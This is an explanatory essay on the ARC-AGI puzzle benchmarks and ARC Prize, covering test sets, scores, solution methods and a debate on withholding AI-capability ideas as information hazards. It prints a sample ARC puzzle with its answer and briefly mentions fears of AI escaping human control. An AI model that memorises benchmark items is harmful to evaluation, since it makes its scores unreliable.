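# ARC-AGI and the ARC Prize: What Happened When a Gap in AI Was Named in Public

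## What it means to publish a gap in what AI can do

ARC-AGI is a series of three puzzle tests that people find easy and that AI systems did badly on when each came out. François Chollet, the creator of Keras, a widely used neural-network library, published the first in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. He believed that the AI of the day lacked something essential to general intelligence, and he meant the puzzles to expose that gap. In June 2024 he and Mike Knoop, co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched the ARC Prize, a contest with more than $1 million for people who could bring machines up to the human level and would publish their methods. Scores are now very high on all three tests. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2, a model of November 2026, at 98.5%, 95.8% and 100%, though the 100% score depends on a generous test set-up.

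A capability gap is something people do easily and current AI systems do badly, stated precisely enough to test. A missing ingredient is the idea or mechanism whose absence is supposed to explain the gap. People can agree that AI systems fail a test while disagreeing about why, and a company can close the gap without settling that disagreement.

### A puzzle worked by hand

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, or task, has a few pairs of grids (usually three) and a test grid. The same rule turns the input grid into the output grid in every pair. The solver has to work out the rule and draw the missing output for the test grid, cell by cell, in at most two attempts. Grids can be up to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours.

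Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC Prize 2024*, the organisers' report on the first year of the contest, print one task as an illustration. Its rule works just as well on smaller grids, with digits for colours and dots for the background:

```
Example 1                 Example 2
input       output        input       output
. . . . .   . . . . .     . . . . .   4 . 4 . .
. . . . .   . . 7 . .     . 2 . . .   . 2 . . .
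. . 1 . .   . 7 1 7 .     . . . . .   4 . 4 . .
. . . . .   . . 7 . .     . . . . .   . . . . .
. . . . .   . . . . .     . . . . 8   . . . . 8

Test input
. . . . . . .
. 2 . . . . .
. . . . . . .
. . . . . 1 .
. 2 . . . . .
. . . . . . .
. . . 8 . . .
```

In Example 1 the 1 stays where it is and four 7s appear above, below and to either side of it. After that pair alone, a solver might guess that every coloured cell gets a cross of 7s. Example 2 rules this out: the 2 gets 4s at its corners, and the 8 gets nothing. The simplest rule that fits both pairs is to put 7s on the four sides of every 1, put 4s at the four corners of every 2, and leave everything else alone. The test grid is larger than the examples, has two 2s, and mixes 1s with 2s, which neither example does, but the rule carries over without trouble:

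```
Answer
4 . 4 . . . .
. 2 . . . . .
4 . 4 . . 7 .
4 . 4 . 7 1 7
. 2 . . . 7 .
4 . 4 . . . .
. . . 8 . . .
```

The rule that 7s belong beside a 1 applies only to this puzzle, so a solver can't look it up in an encyclopedia. The next puzzle might make objects fall as if under gravity, or erase everything except the largest shape, two examples from Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026). According to Chollet and colleagues, the solver does need some basic notions that children typically have before the age of four, such as what counts as an object, what lies inside what, and how to count small numbers. A system that has read most of the internet has little advantage, and the early results support this. OpenAI's GPT-3, given the puzzles directly, solved none of the public evaluation tasks, and no entry based on deep learning (the training of large neural networks on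 data) scored above 1% in the first contest in 2020.

Practice on puzzles of the same kind helps a good deal. Cognizant's researchers trained a very small model from scratch on ARC data alone and report that it solved about 76% of the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1. The company was reporting on its own work, its researchers could look at the puzzles, and the same model solved only about 17% of ARC-AGI-2. But preparation helped on hidden puzzles too. The entries to the 2020 contest mostly tried out combinations of ready-made grid operations by brute force, and Chollet and colleagues later found that 49% of the private tasks had been solved by at least one entry. The first version of the test therefore only partly met its aim that nobody should be able to prepare for it, and a good score on it is weaker evidence of general intelligence than it was meant to be.

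### Which puzzles a system has already seen

A score on ARC-AGI means little unless you know which set of puzzles it came from. ARC-AGI-1 has 1,000 tasks, and 800 of them are public. The public tasks are split into 400 easy ones for training and 400 harder ones for evaluation. Anyone can download them, so their solutions can end up in a model's training data.

Another 100 tasks form the semi-private set, which the organisers use to test commercial models. These models run on their makers' computers, so ARC Prize has to send the puzzles to the companies and accept some risk of a leak. The last 100 tasks form the private set. For this set, contestants submit their programs to Kaggle, a platform for data-science contests, which runs them on a machine with no internet connection. In 2024 each program had 12 hours and a single graphics processor.

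People have confused these sets in public. Melanie Mitchell describes an example in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* (2024). A week after the prize was announced, the AI researcher Buck Shlegeris posted that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had scored 51% with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The record at the time was 34%, but that was on the private set, and Greenblatt's score was on a sample of the public one. His method could not run on the private set because it needed the internet and more than 12 hours. It later scored 43% on the semi-private set, which was still a striking result.

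The choice of set can change a score by more than that. One 2024 system, by Ekin Akyürek's team, solved 62.8% of the public evaluation tasks and 47.5% of the semi-private ones. Chollet and colleagues treat a difference of more than ten points as a sign of overfitting, meaning that a system is tuned to the particular puzzles its builders had. They also suspect that the sets differ somewhat in difficulty, which may explain part of the drop. Keeping a set secret doesn't protect it forever, because each score reveals a little about the tasks. By the end of 2024, contestants had received about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks.

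ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 also have public, semi-private and private sets. Outside the contest, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes teams' self-reported scores on public puzzles. The organisers do not vouch for these scores.

### How a machine goes about it

A language model is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. It writes the answer grid straight away when given the puzzle above as rows of digits. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write a long chain of thought before it answers, so it can try the "cross of 7s" rule, find that Example 2 contradicts it, and look for a better rule.

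Program synthesis means searching for a program that turns every example input into its output, then running that program on the test grid. For the puzzle above, the program needs only two instructions, one for the 1s and one for the 2s. Checking a candidate program is fast, but the number of candidates multiplies with every instruction added, so blind search soon becomes impractical.

Test-time training changes a language model's weights, the numbers that are set during training, shape the model's behaviour and normally stay fixed afterwards. Before the model answers a puzzle, a program briefly trains it on that puzzle's examples. Because there are so few examples, the program usually adds altered copies of them.

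A harness is the software that gives a model its task and controls what it remembers between steps. It matters far more for ARC-AGI-3 than for a single grid puzzle, because ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, where a model has to make many moves and learn from each. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports that the same model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize uses the Standard score to compare models on equal terms and the Provider Adapter score to see what a model can do with the memory features its maker built for it.

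### Four things a researcher can publish

A researcher who says in public that AI lacks something may be giving away very little or nearly everything.

The least specific way to publish a gap is to claim only that something is missing. Chollet did this in 2017, when he wrote about the limits of deep learning in a textbook. He and Knoop did it again at the launch of the prize in 2024, with the words "AGI progress has stalled. New ideas are needed" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). Such a claim is easy to dismiss, and it doesn't tell readers who accept it what to build.

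A gap is harder to ignore when a test measures it. Chollet published such a test in 2019, along with a formal definition of intelligence as the ability to pick up new skills efficiently, and ARC Prize followed it with two more tests, in 2025 and 2026. Developers can use a test to check whether an attempt has worked, though it doesn't show them how to pass. Even those who reject Chollet's theory of intelligence can try one idea after another and keep whatever raises the score.

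When Chollet described the gap in 2019, he also suggested a possible way to close it, which was to use neural networks to guide program synthesis and so reduce the number of programs to try. He set out the approach in detail in a talk in November 2020, but the best score on the private set rose only from 20% that year to 33% by early 2024. The idea did not become practical until 2023, when language models became good enough at writing code. At the end of 2024, Chollet and colleagues still could not say that guided search clearly beat brute force with the same amount of compute, so the idea may not be the right one.

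The most specific thing to publish is a working method, with code that others can run even if they don't understand why it works. For ARC-AGI-1, contestants made the important releases in 2024, because the rules gave prizes only to teams that published their solutions. The winning team, the ARChitects, released a system that used test-time training and scored 53.5% on the private set. Akyürek's team also released its system.

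These are hard to separate in practice. Keeping code private does not keep a method private once rivals know roughly what it is and can see that it works. The team MindsAI pioneered test-time training on ARC puzzles in 2023 and reached the highest score of the 2024 contest, 55.5%, but kept its code private and gave up the prize. Mitchell notes that its members had talked about the basic idea in interviews and podcasts, and Chollet and colleagues write that MindsAI inspired many other teams to invent their own versions.

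Some people argue that researchers who think they know an ingredient missing from current AI should not publish it, because others would use it to build dangerous AI sooner. This withholding argument rests on the idea of an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information, so it applies most strongly to the researchers who are most likely to be right.

Chollet published a claim, a test and a remedy, then co-founded a contest that paid other people to publish working methods. Few actions would go further against the withholding argument's advice. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that advice should extend to a test, which measures a gap without naming any missing ingredient.

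### How long each gap lasted

A score of 85% is a convenient mark for the closing of a gap because it was the threshold for the contest's Grand Prize, but it only roughly represents human performance. Mitchell connects it to a study in which online workers averaged about 84% on forty of the easier training tasks. Two people who tried the original private set scored 97% and 98%. For ARC-AGI-2, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers' report on the second year, says people can solve "100%" of the tasks, meaning that at least two of the people who tried each task solved it, not that any one person solved them all. The ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how many moves a system needs compared with people, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, so 85% there does not mean that a system won 85% of the games.

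ARC Prize announced ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026. The latest contest results in the table come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a short news report. The winning team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), gives the same winning score.

| Version | Launch | First score near or above 85% | Test set | Harness |
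|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | December 2024: OpenAI's o3, 87.5% | Semi-private | None (single puzzles) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | February 2026: Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, 84.6% | Semi-private | None (single puzzles) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Announced 4 December 2026: four teams above 85%, the best (Fields Model) at 91.25% | Private | None (contest programs, run offline) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 3 September 2026: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 99.9% | Semi-private | Provider Adapter |
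| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Not above 85% by 4 December 2026; best 81.2%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | ARC Prize's comparison of commercial models | Standard |

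## 2019 to 2023: Chollet states what is missing and offers a test for it

Chollet (2019), then an engineer at Google, introduced the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles at the end of a long theoretical paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Most of the paper is about what "intelligence" ought to mean and how one might measure it in a machine, and the 1,000 tasks were his attempt at a test to fit the answer. People mostly remember the paper for the test, but Chollet also diagnosed what was wrong with deep learning and suggested in some detail what to build instead. Those parts also matter for judging whether publishing the paper sped up AI.

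### Skill, and the ability to acquire it

Chollet objected that AI researchers pick a task, such as chess or recognising objects in photographs, and treat a higher score on it as a step towards intelligence. A developer can get a high score without giving the machine any intelligence, either by hand-coding the solution or by supplying so much training data that nearly every new case resembles an old one. His example is chess, which some researchers in the 1970s hoped would teach them a good deal about thinking in general. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but building a machine that could play chess had taught the field little about thinking in general.

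He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Chollet distinguishes several levels of generalisation, according to how far a task can differ from what the system already knows. A program that plays noughts and crosses by running through every possible game doesn't generalise at all, because no position can be new to it. An image classifier trained on thousands of pictures of cats and dogs has local generalisation. It can classify new pictures, provided they come from the same sort of source and the training pictures covered that source densely. Broad generalisation means handling situations nobody foresaw, across a family of related tasks. A household robot that could make coffee in a stranger's kitchen would have it. Extreme generalisation extends to tasks that share only abstract features with anything the system has done before, and living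 things, especially humans, are the only known examples.

A task can also be new to a program but familiar to its developer, whose understanding can end up in the program. Chollet wanted situations that were new to both, so he kept 200 of the tasks secret. *First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge* (Ferré, 2021) illustrates the point with a system trained on cats, which can recognise a cat it has never seen but can't learn to recognise horses from a few examples the way a young child can.

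### What deep learning lacked

Chollet argued that deep learning achieves only local generalisation. The systems of 2019 needed large amounts of data, failed when a situation differed slightly from their training data or their makers' assumptions, and could not take on a new task without a lot of human help. Machine learning had aimed at local generalisation since the 1950s, so his criticism applied to nearly the whole field, including neural networks, its most successful product. He concluded that no existing machine-learning technique looked capable of approaching ARC.

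This diagnosis describes a missing ability more than a missing mechanism. A reader would learn from it that AI systems needed to adapt to new tasks from a handful of examples, but not what to change in a neural network. Chollet and colleagues were more specific five years later. They wrote that standard deep learning fails on new puzzles because a model relates each new situation to its training data and does not adapt or recombine its knowledge at test time. That explanation points much more directly to a fix, which is to let the model learn or search after it has seen the puzzle. But by then several teams had already done this successfully.

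### The definition, with numbers

To compare how efficiently two systems learn, you have to know what knowledge each started with, which Chollet calls its priors. For human priors, he relies on the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke's theory of Core Knowledge. The childhood notions that ARC assumes come from this theory, which also includes elementary geometry and the idea of agents that pursue goals. Chollet limited ARC to these priors as far as he could, so that a person and a machine could start with roughly the same knowledge.

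The formal definition measures everything in bits. It uses algorithmic information theory, in which the complexity of a thing is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Take a task, and the shortest program that performs it to some required standard. The definition then uses three quantities, each expressed as a fraction of that program's length:

- **Priors** are the part of the solution that the system's initial state already contains.
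- **Experience** is the relevant information, new to the system, that it receives during training. A slow learner that has to see the same thing again and again pays for it each time, so this number can exceed 1.
- **Generalisation difficulty** is the part of the solution that you would still lack if you had the system's initial state and the simplest program that fits the training examples. It is high when the obvious reading of the examples fails on the test.

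In simplified form:

```
                       generalisation difficulty
score on one task  =  ---------------------------
                          priors + experience
```

The full version also multiplies by the required skill level, weights each possible course of training by its probability, and averages over a range of tasks according to how much each one matters to us.

As a made-up example, suppose the shortest solution to a task is 100 bits long and three systems learn the task to the same standard.

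| System | Generalisation difficulty | Priors | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner: knows 30 bits at the start, gets 70 from a few examples | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Prepared system: its developer wrote in 90 bits beforehand | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Data-hungry system: knows 10 bits at the start, needs thousands of examples | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1.90 | 0.025 |

A conventional benchmark would rank all three as equals. On Chollet's measure, the quick learner is eight times as intelligent as the prepared system and sixteen times as intelligent as the data-hungry one. Its few examples contain the information it needs, but the simplest program that fits them would miss 40 bits of the solution even with its priors, so the learner has to infer more from the examples than that program captures. For the other two systems, the simplest such program would miss almost none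 of the solution, in one case because of what the developer built in and in the other because of the large amount of training data.

Nobody can calculate these numbers for a real system, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a task. The formula also leaves out computation. Chollet mentions that one could include computing time, energy and risk, but he counts only information, so trying a billion programs on every puzzle doesn't lower a system's rating. By the end of 2024 this omission had started to cause problems. Chollet and colleagues wrote then that a score should be read as the result of a method and the amount of computation it used, because any method that searches can score higher by searching longer.

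A bigger difference between the definition and the test is that ARC measures skill, because it counts solved puzzles. Secrecy and simple grids discourage preparation, but a developer can still write a large library of grid operations or generate a million practice puzzles without being penalised in the score. Chollet admitted that ARC did not quantify generalisation difficulty, that he had not established the test's validity (whether a good score predicts anything else), and that 1,000 tasks might be too few and too alike. *PotARCin* (2026), a study of what high scores on ARC-AGI-1 really demonstrate, takes "skill acquisition" in ARC to mean only inferring a rule from the examples in one puzzle. That narrower reading excludes whatever a model absorbed in earlier training, which Chollet's formula would count against the model as priors.

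Critics have also objected to the definition itself. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, grants that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole notion reduces to it. That seems right as a point about the word, but it does little to weaken Chollet's proposal, since he needed a target that engineers could use. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a more practical worry, that the approach ties general intelligence so tightly to one class of puzzle that it ends up measuring an aptitude for those puzzles. This objection applies to an ARC score but not to the formula, which allows for any range of tasks.

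### What Chollet told people to build

A researcher who wanted to solve ARC, Chollet suggested, might best think of it as a problem in program synthesis. He sketched a solver:

1. Design a small programming language for grids, with the notions of Core Knowledge as its building blocks. He thought this step critical to progress in general AI.
2. For each puzzle, generate candidate programs that turn the example inputs into their outputs, and reuse pieces of programs that worked on earlier puzzles.
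3. Rank the candidates by how simple they are, or by a measure of likelihood learned from earlier solutions. He warned that the simplest program to fit the examples would often be wrong on the test.
4. Run the best three on the test grid.

Learning from data has only a small part in this sketch, where it helps to rank the candidates. Chollet described a larger role for neural networks, as a guide to the search, in his talk of November 2020. He also concluded more broadly from his definition that researchers should stop treating an AI agent as one black box, and should separate the part that produces skills from the skills it produces. He thought of that part as an engine for writing programs, and he encouraged work on human-like priors and on the order in which a system is given its lessons.

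Chollet thought that if a machine could solve ARC at the human level, people could program it to do a wide range of everyday tasks by showing it a few demonstrations. He called this claim highly speculative and recalled that earlier hopes for chess had been disappointed. He also acknowledged that ARC might have shortcuts that required no intelligence.

### The 2020 contest

Kaggle ran the first public contest on ARC in the spring of 2020, with $20,000 in prizes, and 913 teams entered. It tested their programs on 100 of the secret tasks and allowed three attempts at each test grid, one more than the rules allow now. According to Weights & Biases' *Thoughts on the ARC benchmark*, the organisers were confident that nobody would solve even 20 of the 100. The winner solved 21 (some accounts round this to 20%). The contest also had a serious flaw, according to the same commentary. The public leaderboard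 used all 100 tasks, and no others were held back for the final ranking. Contestants could therefore adjust their programs against the tasks that would decide the result, which probably raised the scores a little.

The winner, who goes by icecuber, wrote 142 elementary grid transformations by hand and had a computer search for chains of them. Suppose that the library includes operations to split a grid into separate shapes, to keep the largest shape and to mirror a grid, and that the hidden rule of a puzzle is "find the largest shape and show its mirror image". A search of this kind goes roughly as follows:

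1. Apply every operation to the input grid of each example and store the results.
2. Compare the results with the example outputs. None matches yet, because no single operation does the whole job.
3. Apply every operation to every stored result, which gives all chains of two operations, and then do it again for chains of three.
4. The chain "split, keep the largest, mirror" now reproduces the output in every example, so keep it.
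5. Run that chain on the test grid and submit the answer. If other chains also fit the examples, use the remaining attempts on them.

The program can find a rule without understanding what a shape is for, but the number of chains it has to search grows quickly. With 142 operations there are 20,164 chains of two, about 2.9 million chains of three and about 407 million chains of four. Discarding duplicates helps, but any rule that takes six or seven steps is soon out of reach, and so is any rule that needs an operation the author never thought of. The cross-and-corner puzzle from the previous section would be trivial with an operation for drawing crosses around cells of a given colour. Without one, the search could run for a long time and find nothing.

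This broadly follows Chollet's own proposal, which combined a language for grids, a set of candidate solutions, and a way to choose among them. The winner left out the parts meant to make the solver learn, such as reusing earlier solutions and training it to predict what to try first. By Chollet's definition, the 142 operations are priors, and most of the intelligence belonged to the person who chose them. Ferré quotes the winner as saying, "Unfortunately, I don't feel like my solution itself brings us closer to AGI."

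More sophisticated methods did worse. One contestant used a similar library but generated programs through a process modelled on evolution, and solved 3% of the contest tasks. None of the deep-learning entries solved more than 1%.

Melanie Mitchell reports in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* that combining the top two methods gave a score of 31%, ten points above the winner alone, and that pooling every entry brings the figure to 49%. No contestant could have scored 49% by submitting that pool, because someone would still have had to pick the right answers from among many wrong ones with only three attempts per grid. But the different libraries evidently had different gaps, and within months of the first contest's opening, hand-built searches, the kind of unintelligent shortcut Chollet had worried about, had together solved about half the test.

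### The quiet years

After the contest a few researchers kept working on ARC, and Ferré's project gives an idea of the pace. His program looks for the shortest description that captures all the example grids of a puzzle, on the principle that the best explanation of the data is the one that compresses it most. For one puzzle it might describe the inputs as two stacked rectangles on a black background, and the output as a grid with the size of the lower rectangle and the colour of the upper one. A person can read the description and see what rule the program has inferred. After a year of work, the program solved 29 of the 400 training tasks, up from 5, and 6 of the 400 harder public tasks, with 30 seconds allowed for each. Ferré had deliberately limited it to points, simple shapes and basic arithmetic, and he found the result encouraging.

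Lab42, an AI laboratory in Davos, Switzerland, organised two further contests, called ARCathon, in 2022 and 2023, each with $100,000 in prizes. According to Chollet and colleagues, progress for most of this time came from better hand-designed languages for the search, notably one by Michael Hodel. Their chart shows the record score on the private set rising from 20.6% to 28.5%, then 31.4%, then 34.3%. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 82 approaches, puts scores below 20% until 2024. This conflicts with the chart and is probably a slip.

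Language models grew enormously over the same years but made little progress on ARC. GPT-3, released in 2020, scored zero on the public evaluation tasks, which closely fitted Chollet's diagnosis. Attempts to beat the record with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed. According to Mitchell, language models given no special help scored around 10% on the training tasks, which are the easy ones. As late as 2024, GPT-4o solved only 9% of the public evaluation tasks and 5% of the semi-private ones when asked directly. If larger models of the same kind were all that was needed, four years of growth should have raised scores more.

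Deep learning broke the pattern in 2023, when Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman of MindsAI began to use test-time training on a pretrained language model. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025), a later account of the method, credits it with helping to win first place in that year's ARCathon. The team also had the model answer altered copies of a puzzle, undid the alterations and took a vote among the answers. This multiplied the score on the private set by 2.6, and test-time training roughly tripled it again. Chollet was right that a network with fixed weights could not do this, but his further judgement that no existing technique could approach ARC looks too pessimistic, since a neural network turned out to be a good base once its weights could adapt.

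### Why the response was so slow

The obvious explanation is that few people cared. The three contests before 2024 offered $220,000 in total, while the 2024 ARC Prize alone offered more than $1 million. Mitchell wrote in 2024 that ARC had a small, devoted following but that most people in AI "barely knew of" it. This is one observer's impression, and nobody seems to have surveyed the field, but she was part of that following and had no reason to understate how well known ARC was.

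Still, the test was fairly well known. Chollet discussed the paper at length in 2020 on the popular Lex Fridman Podcast, in the episode *François Chollet*, and the 2020 contest drew 913 teams, a respectable field for Kaggle. The 2024 contest had a prize fund at least fifty times as large but drew 1,430 teams, only about 1.6 times as many. The ARCathons paid five times as much as the 2020 contest, but the record rose by less than 14 points.

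The best evidence for neglect is how much brute-force search improved once the money arrived. In 2024 Agnis Liukis used it to reach 40% on the private set, nearly double the winning score of 2020. He could build on his predecessors' published code, but the central idea was four years old and needed no language model. His result and the 49% from the pooled entries suggest that much of this score was achievable in 2020, but that nobody did the necessary work for four years.

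That is not enough to reach 85%, though. The more convincing explanation for the rest is that the problem was hard for the tools people had. It was easier for people themselves. A New York University team gave each public evaluation task to ten online workers, and for 99% of the tasks at least one of the ten got it right. But the guided search that Chollet recommended had to wait until language models could write decent code, and test-time training of the MindsAI kind also starts from a capable pretrained model. Even a well-funded team that followed Chollet's advice in 2020 would have had to invent a good deal else first. How much a large laboratory could have done with that head start is unknown, because none is known to have tried.

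Chollet and colleagues instead argue that scores on ARC stood still because progress towards AGI stood still, as the big AI companies were busy making models larger, which improved skill at particular tasks but did nothing for generality. This reasoning holds only if ARC is the measure of progress towards AGI, which is the point in dispute. Their claim about where the companies put their effort is plausible but thinly documented. The organisers report that by the end of 2024 several large corporate laboratories had started internal work on ARC and seven well-funded startups had shifted their priorities towards it, but they don't name any of them. The report suggests that little work on ARC was going on before then.

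Scaling drew attention away from ARC, but it also produced the language models that the successful methods of 2023 and 2024 were built around. The companies that ignored Chollet's paper were building the part his recipe lacked, for unrelated reasons. The evidence doesn't support an exact number for each cause, but I think the rough division is fairly clear. Neglect can explain why scores were 20% to 34% when 40% was possible, and missing tools can explain most of the gap above 40%.

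## The argument for keeping a missing ingredient private

Some people who share Chollet's doubts about language models think a researcher in his position should at least keep any suggested remedy private. They fear that very capable AI could escape human control and perhaps kill everyone, and they don't want to bring it closer before anyone knows how to make it safe. Chollet and Knoop later based a contest on the opposite view.

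### Five premises

Spelled out, the withholding argument has five premises:

1. Language models of the present kind cannot reach general intelligence.
2. They lack an idea more than they lack computing power.
3. The researcher has that idea, or a useful part of it.
4. Publishing it would bring it into use sooner.
5. Sooner is worse.

The argument concludes that the researcher should keep quiet. It needs all five premises, which makes it less certain than it may feel to someone who finds each of them plausible. Suppose you think each one is 80% likely, given the ones before it. The chance that all five are true is then 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%. At 60% each, it is about 8%. Someone who thinks that publishing could contribute to human extinction may still find 8% enough reason to keep quiet. But silence also has disadvantages, which the researcher faces whether or not the premises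 are true.

Keeping a missing ingredient private can delay general intelligence only if language models can't reach it without that ingredient. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, gives an example of what he thinks language models will never do: write a business plan, found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue, with no human help at any point. He expected the world to find out "quite soon" whether he was right. One success would count heavily against him, while repeated failures by larger and better-trained models would be weaker evidence in his favour, since the next model might succeed.

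A reader who commented on *Foom & Doom 1* took a middle position, expecting general intelligence to look like "extra stuff stapled to an LLM" (a large language model). If so, something is missing, but the companies that already have the models could add it quickly. A researcher who knew what it was would have a more urgent reason to keep quiet than in Byrnes's picture, where an entirely new kind of AI first has to get beyond toy demonstrations.

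An idea is less dangerous if only a handful of companies can afford the computing power to use it. Byrnes thinks the brain shows that others could afford it too. He describes the human cortex as more or less one learning algorithm, repeated in about 100 million similar units. Its design fits in a fairly small genome, yet people have used it to invent farming, science and rockets. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level AI from scratch.

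The brain shows that a suitable algorithm exists, but not that it would need little computing power on a computer, because cortical learning suits the brain's hardware, while engineers have fitted language models to the chips they run on. Byrnes's guess would be more plausible if small groups with modest equipment began to beat the large companies at building systems that learn new things, and less plausible if systems' abilities kept rising with the money spent on them, whatever the method.

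The case for secrecy may also depend on which ability is missing. Some abilities might resemble pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, where each improvement costs about ten times as much as the last. Others might resemble reasoning, which a university group could add to an existing model for less than $5,000 in processor time. Publishing a cheap method helps everybody, while publishing an expensive one mostly helps a few laboratories that have large research staffs of their own. Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of people and organisations could use a cheap method to train a superintelligence, an AI far better than humans at essentially everything, and that knowing what was running in the giant data centres would then help governments only a little.

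Even the researcher may not know whether the idea is any good. Many clever ideas in deep learning came to nothing, and some of the methods that did work arguably did so for reasons other than the ones their inventors gave. A prototype that learned new things from unusually little data would be good evidence. An untested idea is weak evidence at best, and one that keeps failing in experiments probably isn't the missing ingredient. But running those experiments means trying to build more capable AI, so a researcher who refuses on principle to run them can't be very sure the idea is worth keeping private.

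Publication brings an idea into use sooner only if other people notice it, believe it and would otherwise have taken longer to find it. Evidence for this would include projects that clearly began because of the publication, or a long wait before anyone else found the idea independently. If several groups reached the idea within weeks of one another, publishing it made little difference.

Byrnes also thinks it would be better to invent general AI "later than sooner", other things equal, because researchers still have a lot of work to do on alignment, the problem of giving an AI the aims its makers intend. This argument is persuasive if safety research can make steady progress before the new systems exist. It is less persuasive if researchers learn mostly by studying the systems themselves, or if governments act only once they can see AI becoming more capable. Delay could also make the eventual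 change more abrupt, because manufacturers would keep making chips in the meantime. Byrnes already expects there to be enough chips to run hundreds of millions of human-level AIs when the new kind of AI arrives.

### From Bostrom's catalogue to a rule

Much of the vocabulary predates the debate about language models. *Information Hazards* (2011), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, catalogues the ways true information can do harm and distinguishes data hazards from idea hazards. The genetic sequence of a lethal germ is a data hazard, while an idea hazard can be harmful without such details. For example, the idea of making a bomb from nuclear fission may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, and sometimes just knowing that somebody else has succeeded helps.

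Bostrom also described attention hazards, which arise when someone draws attention to a powerful idea that is already public. Anyone who wants to do harm has countless possibilities to search through, and a discussion of the most promising ones saves them a lot of work. So the fact that an idea was already public does not justify publishing it again.

In AI, a one-sentence description of the missing mechanism could be an idea hazard. A test that names no mechanism looks more like an attention hazard, since it shows developers where to look without giving them the idea. These categories don't settle what to do, because Bostrom deliberately left open how common or serious such harms are and how they compare with the benefits of knowledge. He also warned that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, citing *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher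 tried to ban it.

In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, adopted a rule because of a worry of this kind. MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* said that most results would "remain internal-only unless there is an explicit decision to release those results". MIRI's researchers were trying to become less confused about basic questions, such as how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements. Nate Soares, the executive director, didn't claim to have a missing ingredient, and he thought the findings so far were of little practical use to people building AI, but he worried about where such findings might lead.

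Soares explained the worry with two analogies. Interval arithmetic calculates with a lower and an upper bound instead of a single rounded number. It keeps rounding errors under control but never makes a calculation faster, so a safety discovery of that sort would be fine to publish. The second analogy was probability theory, which can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself but was central to how people discovered the methods that can. Soares thought it very hard to tell in advance which of the two a given insight would resemble, so he favoured delaying publication, possibly for a very long time.

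He also recognised that the danger depended on how far AI had already come. If deep learning was on the brink of general intelligence, MIRI's ideas were unlikely to have much influence on it. The staff disagreed about how close it was, and Soares didn't want a policy that was safe only if it was very close.

Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) reported that Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, thought the experiment worthwhile if only because it "generates data for the community" about the consequences. Soares expected the policy to speed up research on balance, but outsiders can't judge whether it did because they haven't seen the results. In 2024, after several years of reconsidering its strategy, MIRI made policy and communications its main focus. An organisation can change course for many reasons, so this is weak evidence of whether secrecy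 helped or hurt its research.

Some people in AI safety have since called for a much stricter rule, under which researchers would share almost no ideas about AI in public, including ideas meant to make it safer. They argue that far more people are working to make AI capable than to make it safe, so a finding useful for both mostly speeds up the dangerous work. They would apply the rule even to minor or already known ideas, because they believe small effects add up and most people haven't given the known ideas the attention they deserve. They don't think a warning label helps either, because it shows readers which ideas are powerful.

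The imbalance in numbers can also count against the strict rule. Suppose ten people work on making AI more capable for every one who works on making it safe, and all are equally good. If every safety researcher switched to capabilities work, capabilities would advance only about 10% faster. But if safety researchers had to work without one another's results because of the rule, their progress might easily fall by half. The rule would then give up a lot of safety research to prevent a small speed-up in capabilities.

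Its supporters can reply that some safety findings are unusually useful for building AI. Their best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and helped turn erratic text predictors into popular products. Researchers disagree about how much it sped up AI development. One such case would justify caution about similar work, but it is a weak reason to keep all findings private.

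### What Byrnes says and doesn't say

Byrnes comes closer than MIRI did to holding all five premises. He believes that language models lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", and that the path to general AI depends on researchers who play with toy models and post their results and code online. Once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, he expects it to need perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of further work to become superintelligent. He contrasts this with the millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of how language models might become superintelligent. He expects the transition to take at most two years, and possibly no time at all if a single training run produces superintelligence.

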